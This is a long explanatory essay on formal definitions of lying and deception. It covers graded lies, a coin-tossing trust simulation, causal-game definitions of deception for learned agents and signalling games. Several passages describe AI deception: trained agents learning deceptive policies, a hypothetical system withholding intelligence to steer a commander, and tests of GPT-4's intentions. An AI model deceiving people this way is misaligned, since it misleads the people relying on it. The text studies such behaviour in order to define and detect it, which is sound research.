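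*Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026), a conference abstract, defines the degree of a lie as the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. Subtraction keeps the direction of the error, so the overstatement in Marsili's example scores 0.25 and the understatement scores −0.25.

Jung does not specify numbers for assertions or a threshold for lying. The definition needs a threshold, because almost anyone who makes a flat statement without being certain of it will score above zero. But it is doubtful that any threshold would work. Suppose "definitely" counts as 1, a flat statement as 0.9 and "maybe" as 0.5. Then three different speakers all score 0.5:

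- Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it is raining in Madrid says, "It is definitely raining."
- Someone with a credence of 0.4 says, "It is raining."
- Someone who is certain that it is not raining says, "Maybe it is raining."

On Marsili's 2014 account, only the flat statement is a lie. The person who says "definitely" is guessing or bullshitting, and the person who says "maybe" is making a misleading suggestion without asserting anything. Marsili argues that strong commitment cannot make up for weak insincerity, or strong insincerity for weak commitment. If that is right, a program has to check commitment and insincerity separately, because the difference between them does not show which is too low.

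Jung prefers subtraction to Krauss's requirement partly because bald-faced lies do not leave the audience worse off. This objection seems mistaken, because Krauss's requirement concerns what would happen if the audience trusted the speaker. A dean who knows that his student cheated would be worse off if he trusted her denial.

### One car under three definitions

The table below applies the three definitions to the dealer who says a car is sound. In each row, the dealer expects the buyer's credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and a flat statement again counts as 0.9.

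| Dealer's credence that the car is sound | Marsili: more likely false than true? | Krauss: expected damage | Jung: degree of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | No | −0.03 | 0.2 |

All three give the same verdict on the original dealer, whose credence was 0.1. They differ on the dealer whose credence is 0.6, who thinks the car is probably sound but expects to leave the buyer overconfident. Under Krauss's requirement, the verdict changes when the dealer's credence reaches 0.65, which is halfway between the buyer's old and new credences, so the threshold depends on the buyer.

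Under Krauss's condition, the credence below which a statement counts as a lie can also fall below 0.5. Krauss reports a case, due to a referee, in which a speaker has a credence of 0.6 in p and knows that the hearer's credence is 0.9. The speaker says that p is false, expecting the hearer's credence to drop to about 0.6. This meets Marsili's condition, since the speaker's credence in the statement is only 0.4. But it fails Krauss's condition, because the speaker expects the hearer to become more accurate. The traditional definition would also exclude it, because the speaker does not intend to deceive. A simulation in which agents exaggerate to correct one another would contain many such statements.

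### A magician and eleven coins

Krauss's requirement concerns the damage a speaker expects. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, simulated the damage hearers suffer over a long series of lies. They adopt Marsili's condition and call a lie categorical, or outright, if the speaker is certain that the statement is false. They suspected that partial lies might do more harm in the long run than categorical ones, because partial liars are harder to catch. For example, a weatherman who believes there is a 30 percent chance of rain might forecast rain to keep the golf course empty. Such forecasts will come true three times in ten, and otherwise he can say that the weather is hard to predict.

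In the simulation, a magician has 11 coins that look alike. One never lands heads, one lands heads 10 percent of the time, and so on in steps of 10 percent up to a coin that always lands heads. The magician picks one and tosses it 500 times. The player knows what the 11 coins are like but not which one the magician picked, and starts with a credence of 1/11 in each. Every round has four steps:

1. The magician announces how the coin will land.
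2. The player adjusts her credences in light of the announcement, depending on how far she trusts the magician.
3. The coin lands, and the player adjusts her credences again.
4. The player adjusts her trust.

Trust is the player's estimate of how likely the magician's predictions are to be true. Trpin and colleagues calculate it with Laplace's rule of succession:

trust = (true predictions + 1) / (all predictions + 2)

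Trust is 1/2 before the first toss. It rises to 4/5 after three true predictions, and if seven false ones follow, it drops to 4/12, or 0.33. Trust can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. If a player's trust were exactly 1, she would treat a prediction of "tails" as if she had seen the coin land tails. Her credence in the always-heads coin would fall to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

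To learn from an announcement, the player needs to know how likely the magician was to make it with each coin. Trpin and colleagues mix two possibilities, weighted by trust:

P("heads" | coin) = trust × P(heads | coin) + (1 − trust) × P(tails | coin)

For the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.7 when trust is 0.75. When trust is 0.5, it gives 0.5 for every coin, so the player learns nothing from the announcement. When trust is close to 0, she takes "heads" to mean tails. To update her beliefs, she multiplies her credence in each coin by the likelihood for that coin and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is Bayes' rule.

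The magician lies in one of three styles. A simple liar names the less likely side, or tails if the coin is fair. A gambler tosses the coin in secret, announces the opposite of the result, and then tosses it again in front of the player. A clairvoyant knows how the coin will land and announces the opposite. The inclination to lie is the probability that a given announcement follows the style; otherwise, the magician announces the other side. Trpin and colleagues ran every combination of the three styles, 11 inclinations (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) and 11 coins 1,000 times, for a total of 363,000 runs. For comparison, they simulated players who ignored the announcements and watched the coin.

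They measured epistemic damage mainly with the Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1 − credence in the true coin)² + the sum of the squared credences in the other coins

A player who is certain of the true coin scores 0, and one who is certain of a wrong coin scores 2. At the start, when the player gives each of the 11 coins a probability of 1/11, the score is about 0.91. Trpin and colleagues calculated the score after every round and averaged it over the run. The score does not depend on how close a wrong coin is to the right one. If the true coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, a player who gives 0.9 to the 70 percent coin and 0.01 to each of the others scores 1.791, and so does a player who gives 0.9 to the 80 percent coin instead. Trpin and colleagues therefore also recorded the distance between the player's expected probability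 of heads and the true probability. The two players expect heads with probabilities of 0.678 and 0.767, so this distance is smaller for the second player.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the magician picks the 0.8 coin, which lands heads 80 percent of the time, and lies in the simple style at every toss. He says "tails" twice, and the coin lands heads twice.

In round one, trust is 0.5, so the player ignores the announcement. When the coin lands heads, she multiplies her credence in each coin by its chance of heads and rescales the results to sum to 1. The magician's only prediction so far was false, so trust falls to (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3.

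In round two, the magician's "tails" has a likelihood of 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the 0.8 coin, 2/3 for the coin that always lands heads, and 1/3 for the coin that never does. Because the player distrusts the magician, "tails" makes her more confident that she has a coin that favours heads. The second toss then increases that confidence further, and her trust in the magician falls to 1/4.

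| | Credence in the 0.8 coin | Credence in the 0.9 coin | Credence in the 1.0 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| After the first "tails" | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| After the first toss | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| After the second "tails" | 0.154 | 0.183 | 0.214 |
| After the second toss | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.291 |

If she had ignored both announcements, her final credences in these coins would have been 0.166, 0.210 and 0.260. Listening to the liar raised her credence in the right coin very slightly and in the two wrong coins by more. Her Brier score is therefore worse, at 0.854 instead of 0.838. This is already slight epistemic damage, and her distrust caused it, since she never believed the magician.

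### Which lies did the most damage

When the magician lied at every toss, the most damaging lies were about coins that landed on one side 70 or 80 percent of the time. Trpin and colleagues call these medium lies, and define them as statements to which the speaker gives a chance between 0.6 and 0.9 of being false. They admit that these limits are arbitrary. Outright lies did less damage because a player who hears "tails" about a coin that always lands heads soon takes "tails" to mean heads, and learns from it. Lies about a nearly fair coin did little damage because trust settled near 0.5 and the player stopped listening.

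The pattern was strongest for simple lying, and it depended on the magician lying nearly all the time. If he lies on 60 percent of tosses, trust settles between 0.4 for a coin that always lands on one side and 0.5 for a fair coin, so the player largely ignores him. At every inclination below 0.8, damage no longer peaked at medium lies. Players did worse as the coin became fairer, as they also did when they ignored the magician, because a nearly fair coin takes longer to identify.

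Trpin and colleagues also recorded whether and when the player's credence in the true coin passed certain thresholds. Each round has two steps, the announcement and the toss.

| | Announcements ignored | Simple lying | Gambler's lying | Clairvoyant lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never passed 0.5 | 0% | 19.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Never passed 0.95 | 0% | 43.80% | 6.61% | 0% |
| Never passed 0.99 | 47.93% | 58.68% | 54.55% | 50.41% |
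| Average steps to pass 0.5 | 91.47 | 103.08 | 90.93 | 86.06 |
| Average steps to pass 0.99 | 525.81 | 299.80 | 377.78 | 491.80 |

Each style has 121 combinations of coin and inclination, and the percentages are all multiples of 1/121, so they seem to count combinations, each judged by the average of its runs, rather than single runs. Trpin's data deposit, *Raw data and additional plots for the paper Lying, more or less* (2020), likewise stores average credences for each step. So the 19.01 percent means that in 23 of the 121 combinations, the average player facing a simple liar never gave the true coin more than an even chance.

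Trpin and colleagues see a trade-off between speed and accuracy in these figures. In more than 70 percent of cases, players who used the announcements passed the thresholds sooner than players who ignored them, but they were less accurate overall. A scientist racing a rival team might accept less accuracy for more speed. But the step counts include only the combinations that passed the threshold. Under simple lying, many of the hard combinations did not pass, and leaving them out makes the average look faster. At the 0.5 threshold, where fewer hard combinations were left out, players facing a simple liar were slower than players who ignored the announcements.

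### Why the player ends up with the wrong coin

The player's errors follow from the formulas. Suppose again that a simple liar says "tails" at every toss of the 0.8 coin. His announcements are true about one time in five, so the player's trust in him settles near 0.2. At that level of trust, the likelihood of "tails" is 0.68 for the 0.8 coin and 0.74 for the 0.9 coin. Ten typical tosses, eight heads and two tails, multiply the odds of the 0.9 coin against the 0.8 coin by about 0.64, which moves the player towards the truth. The ten announcements multiply these odds by about 2.33. Together, the tosses and announcements raise the odds of the 0.9 coin by roughly half every ten rounds, so over 500 rounds the player becomes almost certain of the wrong coin.

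The player goes wrong because she treats every "tails" as new evidence. A simple liar says "tails" every time about any coin that favours heads, so his second announcement adds no information to his first. A player who considered that he might be following a fixed rule would stop learning from him after a few rounds. Trpin and colleagues describe their player as arguably rational, and she does apply Bayes' rule correctly, but she starts from a mistaken assumption about how the magician chooses his words. That assumption causes much of the damage they attribute to medium lies.

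When the true coin is the 0.9 coin, the player does not settle on a wrong one, because the only coin more biased toward heads always lands heads and a single tail rules it out. If the set had included a 0.95 coin, the odds of that coin against the 0.9 coin would have grown by about 30 percent every ten rounds once trust had reached its final level of 0.1. The player would then have settled on the wrong coin here too, although her expectation of heads would have been off by only 0.05. The finding that strong partial lies do less damage than medium ones therefore depends partly on the set having no coin between 0.9 and 1.

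The other two styles give the claim less support, and it is unclear whether they consist of partial lies. A clairvoyant knows how the coin will land, so all his lies are outright, whatever the coin's bias. Once the player has worked out his style, she learns each result from his announcement and again from the toss, so she counts it twice. A gambler who tosses the 0.8 coin in secret will see tails one time in five and announce heads. His credence in that announcement is 0.8, so it is not a lie by the condition that Trpin and colleagues adopt, though their program lists it as one.

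The claim also depends on the player being able to check each prediction at once. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge that many real statements can be checked only much later or never. A player who cannot check anything stays at a trust of 0.5 and ignores the magician, but they concede that a hearer who already trusted the liar and could not check would be worse off than anyone in their runs. They present the greater harm of partial lies as a hypothesis for experiments with people, and the simulation hardly supports a stronger claim.

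### Players who begin by trusting

Because people tend to believe what others tell them, Trpin and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which the player starts out trusting. For the first 5, 10, 25 or 50 rounds, she believes the magician to some degree whatever he says. They call this blind trust, but the program randomly draws a new trust level between 0.5 and 1 each round, so she is seldom close to full trust. She then ignores him until the trust calculated from his record falls below a threshold of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. After that, she behaves like the player in the original runs. Trpin and colleagues report 360,000 extra runs, but the factors they list do not multiply to that number.

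Medium lies again did the most damage. Outright lies now did slightly more than strong partial lies. This is because a player who spends the opening rounds hearing "tails" from someone she trusts almost rules out the always-heads coin, and takes a while to believe in it again.

More surprisingly, credulous players mostly suffered less damage than suspicious ones. Trpin and colleagues use the 0.8 coin to explain this. In the trusting phase, the player sees many heads but keeps hearing "tails", and comes to favour the fair coin. When she starts to distrust the magician, she moves through the 0.6 and 0.7 coins to the 0.8 coin, and then to the 0.9 coin, where she stays. She ends up as wrong as the suspicious player, but her average damage is lower because she spent some rounds near the truth. A modeller who recorded only the final credences would not have found this advantage.

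The thresholds may also contribute to it. If a simple liar always says "tails" about a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the calculated trust in him settles near 0.4. A credulous player whose threshold is 0.3 will usually ignore him for the rest of the run. Using distrust misleads the suspicious player, but the rules keep the credulous player from using hers, so she avoids the damage.

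### Liars, mistaken speakers and honest overconfidence

With the inclination to lie set to 0, a magician in the simple style always names the more likely side. For the 0.7 coin he says "heads", which he believes is more likely true than false. Trpin and colleagues call this partial truth-telling, and they found that it did nearly the same damage as partial lying. The damage is similar because the truthful magician is right 70 percent of the time, so trust in him settles near 0.7, while the liar who says "tails" is right 30 percent of the time, so trust in him settles near 0.3. For every coin, the likelihood of "heads" at a trust of 0.7 equals the likelihood of "tails" at a trust of 0.3. Given the same tosses, the player who hears the truthful magician therefore ends up with the same credences as the player who hears the liar.

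This supports Krauss's worry about the speaker at 0.51, since flat statements about uncertain matters can harm a trusting hearer even when the speaker leans towards the truth. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should assert outright only what they are highly confident is true. But the result also means that nobody could identify the liars in these runs from the damage they did. The measure gives a truthful magician and a dishonest one the same score. It gives a low score to the most blatant liar, who says "tails" about a coin he knows always lands heads, although Jung's subtraction would rank that lie highest.

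The trust rule can't pick them out either. It counts true and false predictions and has no term for what the magician believes. Suppose an honest magician thinks he is tossing the 0.2 coin when he is tossing the 0.8 coin. He will sincerely say "tails" every time, and the player's trust in him will fall exactly as it would for a liar. The rule measures reliability, so she will still be right to reverse what he says. But in a simulation where agents punish or avoid liars, this rule would make them punish or avoid the honest magician too.

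A researcher can still separate the two by looking up the magician's credence in the program, since the liar knows which coin he picked. The program has no such record of intention. Trpin and colleagues include the intention to deceive in their definition of lying, but their magician has no goal and never chooses an announcement for its effect on the player. A magician as indifferent as the dealer who recites the garage's script would produce the same run. A magician who wanted to deceive would probably behave differently. He might predict the tosses truthfully until the player trusted him and then start lying, a tactic that Trpin and colleagues mention but leave for future work.

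## Intention to deceive in causal models of games

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposes a definition of deception for agents that learned their behaviour. The magician with the eleven coins has no goals, and the dealer in the Jason car sale has a stored goal that a programmer wrote in. Learned agents have no stored goal to look up, so a researcher who applies the definition infers their beliefs and intentions from what they do and what they would have done in different circumstances.

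### Structural causal games

A structural causal game is a diagram of a situation in which several agents make choices, together with the numbers needed to work out what happens. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed the framework by combining game theory with Judea Pearl's models of cause and effect. The diagram contains three kinds of variable:

- A chance variable is a feature of the world that no agent chooses, such as whether an army is strong.
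- A decision variable is a choice that belongs to one agent.
- A utility variable is a number that one agent tries to make as large as possible.

Solid arrows run from causes to effects. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision is an information link: the agent sees the variable's value before choosing. The modeller specifies how each chance and utility variable depends on the variables with arrows into it, but leaves the decisions open until the agents choose their policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for everything it might observe.

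A setting is one complete outcome of everything random in the game. Fixing the policies and the setting determines the value of every variable. The researcher can then change one part of the diagram (an intervention) and calculate what else would change. The agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example has a defender and an attacker. The defender's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender sees which it is, then defends or retreats. The attacker sees the defender's choice but not the army's strength, then decides whether to attack.

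The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if the attacker does not attack, plus 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. In one equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. An honest defender would retreat whenever its army was weak.

| Army | Defender | Attacker | Defender's utility | Attacker's utility |
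|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Weak | Defends | Holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

A defender that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while an honest one averages 2.8. The attacker averages 0.9 against the defender that always defends and 1 against the honest one.

### Belief, intention and deception

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it. Accepting it roughly means acting as though one knew it was true. Ward and colleagues define belief as acceptance. An agent believes p if it acts as though it knows p is true, and would have acted differently if it had known p was false.

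To test whether the attacker believes that the army is strong, the researcher adds an information link from the army's strength to the attacker's decision. An attacker that could see the strength would attack only weak armies. In the actual game the attacker never attacks, so it acts as though it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the army was weak. By this definition, the attacker always believes that the army is strong, and this belief is false whenever the army is weak.

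An agent intends an outcome if causing that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy. The test is whether another policy would suit the agent just as well if the outcome were guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, in a fire that also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would not want the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

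Suppose the attacker in the war game were certain to leave weak armies alone. The defender would then earn 3 every time from the honest policy, more than the 2.9 it averages by always defending. The defender therefore always defends in order to prevent an attack. In the 2024 version of the test, the researcher guarantees the outcome in as few settings as possible. Here only weak armies need the guarantee, because the attacker leaves a strong army alone under either policy. So the defender intends to prevent an attack only when its army is weak.

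The 2023 paper has a cruder rule, adapted from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it influences. The 2024 paper shows the problem with this kind of rule using a video app whose algorithm earns a reward when the user watches. The algorithm's best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the algorithm intends the user to watch only while asleep. Under the 2024 rule, it intends the user to watch only in cases where its own choice determines whether they do.

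Deception combines belief and intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about p if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes p, and p is false;
- S does not believe p.

When the army is weak, the defender meets all three conditions. It always defends in order to stop the attack, the attacker falsely believes that the army is strong, and the defender does not believe this itself. The defender can see that its army is weak, but it would defend either way. Because its behaviour does not respond to the army's strength, the definition counts it as having no belief about that strength. Even a defender with a strong army doesn't count as believing that its army is strong.

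Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) analyse the same game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, but they state this last condition as the defender not believing that its army is weak, when the definition requires it not to believe that its army is strong. This error does not change the conclusion, because the defender has neither belief under the behavioural test.

### Side effects and mistakes

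Suppose one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief about where the mines are. The signaller does not share that belief, so only the intention condition can keep this from counting as deception. Ward and colleagues say the signaller did not intend the false belief. Their condition refers to the second submarine's decision rather than its belief, but the case still does not count as deception, because the signaller did not intend the course the second submarine took.

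*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gave an earlier definition of deception that had no intention condition. In one of its examples, an AI system is rewarded for accurately predicting a diamond's location. It reports coordinates so precise that a human can't tell from them whether the diamond is still in the vault. The system has an incentive to deceive the human under the 2022 definition, but it does not deceive anyone under the 2023 definition, because its reward is the same whatever the human concludes.

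The condition on the speaker's own belief excludes mistakes. For example, a tennis umpire whose view is 99 percent accurate might call a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to act on the call, and the player forms a false belief, but the call is not deceptive because the umpire believes it too.

This condition works less well for a speaker that acts the same way whatever it learns. Suppose the defender's scouts are right 99 percent of the time, but it always defends, whatever they report. If they mistakenly report that a weak army is strong, the defender is as mistaken as the umpire. But because it would have defended anyway, the behavioural test does not count it as believing the report, and the 2023 definition classifies it as a deceiver. The 2024 account of intention corrects this because an honest defender with the same report would also have defended, so on this occasion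 the defender's policy made no difference to whether an attack came.

### Silence

Ward and colleagues' definition does not require a statement, so it also covers silence. In an example from the 2022 paper, an AI system can pass a secret intelligence report to a human commander or withhold it, without knowing what the report contains. The commander wants to launch nuclear weapons only in response to an attack. The system always prefers that nobody launch.

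Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the report warns of an incoming attack. The commander will not launch without the report, so the system withholds it. If the report did contain a warning, the commander is acting as though no attack were coming, and would have launched if they had known the truth. The system withheld the report to prevent a launch, and it has no belief about what the report contained. In that case, all three conditions hold and the system has deceived the commander.

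Ward and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case, because the system never sees the information. The 2023 definition does not exclude it, since it requires only that the deceiver lack the belief. In this it follows Thomas Carson, whose definition also does not require the deceiver to believe that the proposition is false. But the commander probably does not have a false belief. Someone who gives an attack a 40 percent chance has not concluded that none is coming, and is closer to the person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is. Under the behavioural test, ignorance counts as belief here because the commander must either launch or not launch, and someone sure of peace would also not launch.

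### Hearers with nothing to decide

Suppose the attacker has no troops left. The defender's show of strength convinces it that the defender's army is strong, but it would hold back even if it knew the army was weak. Because the attacker's behaviour doesn't respond to the army's strength, by this definition it has no belief about that strength and can't be deceived about it. In ordinary usage, someone deliberately convinced of a falsehood has been deceived, whether or not they can act on it.

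Under the definition, a simulation in which agents pass on rumours and never act on them would contain no deception in any run. A modeller could make every hearer bet on whether the rumour is true, so that the hearer's belief can affect the bet. But the speaker must then intend to influence the bet, and a speaker that gains nothing from it cannot meet this condition. The modeller would have to give speakers a stake in the bet, which changes the situation being studied. Ward and colleagues list as a limitation that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

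### How far the definition matches philosophical judgement

Ward and colleagues say their examples establish that the definition captures the philosophical concept of deception. The submarine and umpire examples support this. The definition also applies when someone deliberately keeps another person in a false belief, which many philosophers count as deception.

The war game itself gives weaker support. The defender always defends, so the attacker learns nothing from its action. The attacker's credence that the army is strong stays at 0.9 after the defender acts, and this is correct because, over many games, the army is strong 90% of the time. The attacker does worse than it would against an honest defender, but only because an honest defender would have given it more information. Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information in this way is deception.

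The second game that Sahbane and colleagues describe is a clearer case. A number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. One agent, the reporter, sees it and reports a number to another, the bettor, which then bets on what the true number is. The reporter usually gains when the bet is correct. But one time in ten it gains more if the bettor chooses the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2), so it reports that number. A report of "1" raises the bettor's credence in 1 from 1/3 to 0.9, so when the report is false, the bettor is confident of the wrong number. The reporter also fails, for the right reason, to believe its own report, because its action depends on the true number.

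Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the three conditions in every setting, comparing the agent's policy with a reference policy known to be honest. When they trained agents without restrictions, the agents learned deceptive policies in both games. They then tried two remedies. The first, removing the arrow from the speaker's decision to the hearer's during training, produced an honest agent in the war game, but in the number game the agent learned nothing because influencing the bet was its only way to gain. The second, which let the agent adopt a better policy only if the program found no deception in it, produced the best honest policy in both games. These games have one round and few settings, and they warn that checking every setting may be impractical in larger games.

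### The argument for judging by behaviour

Ward and colleagues' case for defining belief and intention by behaviour has four premises:

1. Agents that learn may come to deceive because it helps them reach their goals, even if nobody programmed them to.
2. It is contentious whether such agents have beliefs and intentions as inner states, and researchers struggle to examine those states.
3. Researchers can observe what an agent does, and can change its circumstances to see what else it would do.
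4. When agents have reasons to influence one another's behaviour, what matters is which propositions they act on.

If all four are true, a researcher who wants to find deception in learned agents should define belief and intention by what the agents do.

The agents that Sahbane and colleagues trained illustrate the first premise on a small scale. The premise about observation is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a test's result depends on which agents know about the intervention. To test the defender's intention, the researcher must let the defender know that no attack will come. Otherwise it will keep defending as before. To test the attacker's belief, the researcher gives the attacker extra information while keeping the defender's policy fixed. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents or none see an intervention before choosing their policies. *Characterising Interventions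 in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents see.

An agent's behaviour is also a reliable guide to its reasons only if the agent responds sensibly to changes. Ward and colleagues proved in 2024 that the behavioural test of intention agrees with one based on the agent's own view of the world if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and departs from its default only for a strictly higher utility. Many learned agents don't meet these conditions. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. It had seemed to want the coin, but the test shows that getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going to the end.

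The main objection is to the last premise, because acting as if one believes something is not the same as believing it. Suppose catching a weak army is worth 10 to the attacker instead of 1. Against a defender that always defends, attacking yields an average payoff of 0.1 × 10 = 1, while holding back yields 0.9, so the attacker will attack every time. By the definition it now believes that the army is weak, although it still thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the army is strong. The payoffs therefore set a cut-off between credence and belief, which the definition had seemed not to need.

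For the same reason, the definition can classify an act as deception when it is not. Suppose the army is strong with probability 0.4, and the defender, whatever its strength, openly offers a payment worth 0.3 to an attacker that leaves it alone. Holding back is worth 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.6, so the attacker takes the payment even though it thinks the army is probably weak. If it had known the army was weak, it would have attacked, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.3. It therefore counts as believing that the army is strong. A weak defender also meets the other two conditions, because it paid to prevent an attack and would have paid whatever its strength. By the definition it deceived the attacker, even though it only paid the attacker not to attack.

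Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure. A researcher could measure a learned agent's credence by varying the stakes. In the original war game, the attacker starts attacking when the prize for catching a weak army exceeds 9, so its credence in a strong army is 0.9. This method works only if the agent maximises its expected utility.

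Some philosophers would reject even this improved test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a rival view that an agent believes a proposition only if some structure inside it reflects that proposition, so appropriate behaviour alone is never enough.

### Tests on GPT-4 and later uses

Ward and colleagues tried the intention test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the question added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

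Another exchange gave a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes the same problem for tests of belief, because changing a prompt may alter what a model believes or only lead it to play a role.

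Later researchers have kept different parts of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This excludes the garbled submarine message, but it seems to include a salesman who sincerely believes in a worthless remedy and profits from it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the game Among Us, cites causal games as background and treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the reason for the behaviour central again by separating misleading outputs from the mechanisms that produce them.

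Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use Ward and colleagues' definition in a scheme for grading the risks of deception research. They value it partly because it does not require false statements. A deceptive game character they evaluated used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8 percent of the time, so a program that counted only false statements would have missed most of its deception.

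However, Starace and colleagues change the condition on the deceiver's belief when they adapt the definition to algorithms. The algorithm must not operate as though p is true, and it must behave differently if p is true. The defender in the war game behaves the same way whether its army is strong or weak, so under this version it does not deceive the attacker.

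## False belief in the hearer

A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the male that answers it. Biologists call this deception without supposing that she intends the male to believe anything. To cover such cases, many researchers define deception by its effects, as a signal that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. This definition suits simulations because a program can check both effects without determining what the sender intended.

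### Sender-receiver games

The philosopher David Lewis described sender-receiver games in 1969. In the simplest version, a sender who has seen the state of the world signals to a receiver who has not, and the receiver chooses an act. Each player's reward depends on the state and the act. Economists study the same structure, and *Signaling Games* (2007) traces the earliest work to Spence's model of education as a signal and to a model of signalling by animals.

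Lewis studied games in which both players want the same act. Brian Skyrms (2010) added games in which their interests conflict, and proposed a definition of deception for them. He calls a signal misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises the receiver's probability for a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them but harms the receiver.

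Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe this definition as a generalisation of the traditional one. It replaces the false belief with a shift in probability, so a poker player can deceive an opponent who folds out of doubt without being convinced. It also replaces the intention to deceive with a benefit to the sender. Like the intention condition, the benefit condition excludes accidents, because a signal that benefits its sender tends to recur.

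They accept this general view but argue that Skyrms's version counts too much as misleading. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your credence in each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the ball is under the second cup, your credence in a false state, that it is under the first, has risen. By Skyrms's definition the empty cup misled you, although it only ruled out a wrong answer.

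Skyrms's example has the same structure. In Fallis and Lewis's retelling, males of an imaginary species meet three equally common kinds of female: terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best by mating on the beach. Males prefer to mate on dry land with terrestrial females and in water with amphibious ones. If both kinds send the same signal, the male rules out an aquatic female and chooses the beach. An amphibious female then gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her kind, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms counts this as deception. Fallis and Lewis reply that the male's credence that she is amphibious rose from 1/3 to 1/2, so she only withheld part of the truth.

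A program that counted misleading signals with Skyrms's test would also produce odd totals. Suppose the first of three states is true. One signal changes the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and a second changes them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each signal raises the probability of a false state, so the program counts both as misleading, even though together they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

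### Fallis and Lewis's revision

Fallis and Lewis call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. They do not choose a measure of accuracy, but the Brier score from the coin simulations can be used here. When the amphibious and terrestrial females share a signal, the male's score improves from 0.67 to 0.50. Suppose instead that 7/9 of terrestrial females and only 2/9 of amphibious ones use it. An amphibious female who sends this signal misleads the male, because his credence that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9 and his score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21.

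Fallis and Lewis also revise the test for the sender's benefit. Skyrms compares what the sender earns with what she would earn if the receiver knew the true state. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, a fully informed receiver would leave her with 0, and an uninformative signal would earn her 12. The misleading signal benefits her by Skyrms's comparison, but it is a blunder, and senders who learn from their payoffs will use it less over time. Fallis and Lewis therefore require a benefit that explains why the signal persists. For example, the signal may be part of an equilibrium, or its use may be growing because it earns more than the sender's average payoff. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose anything, since people tell white lies to spare others.

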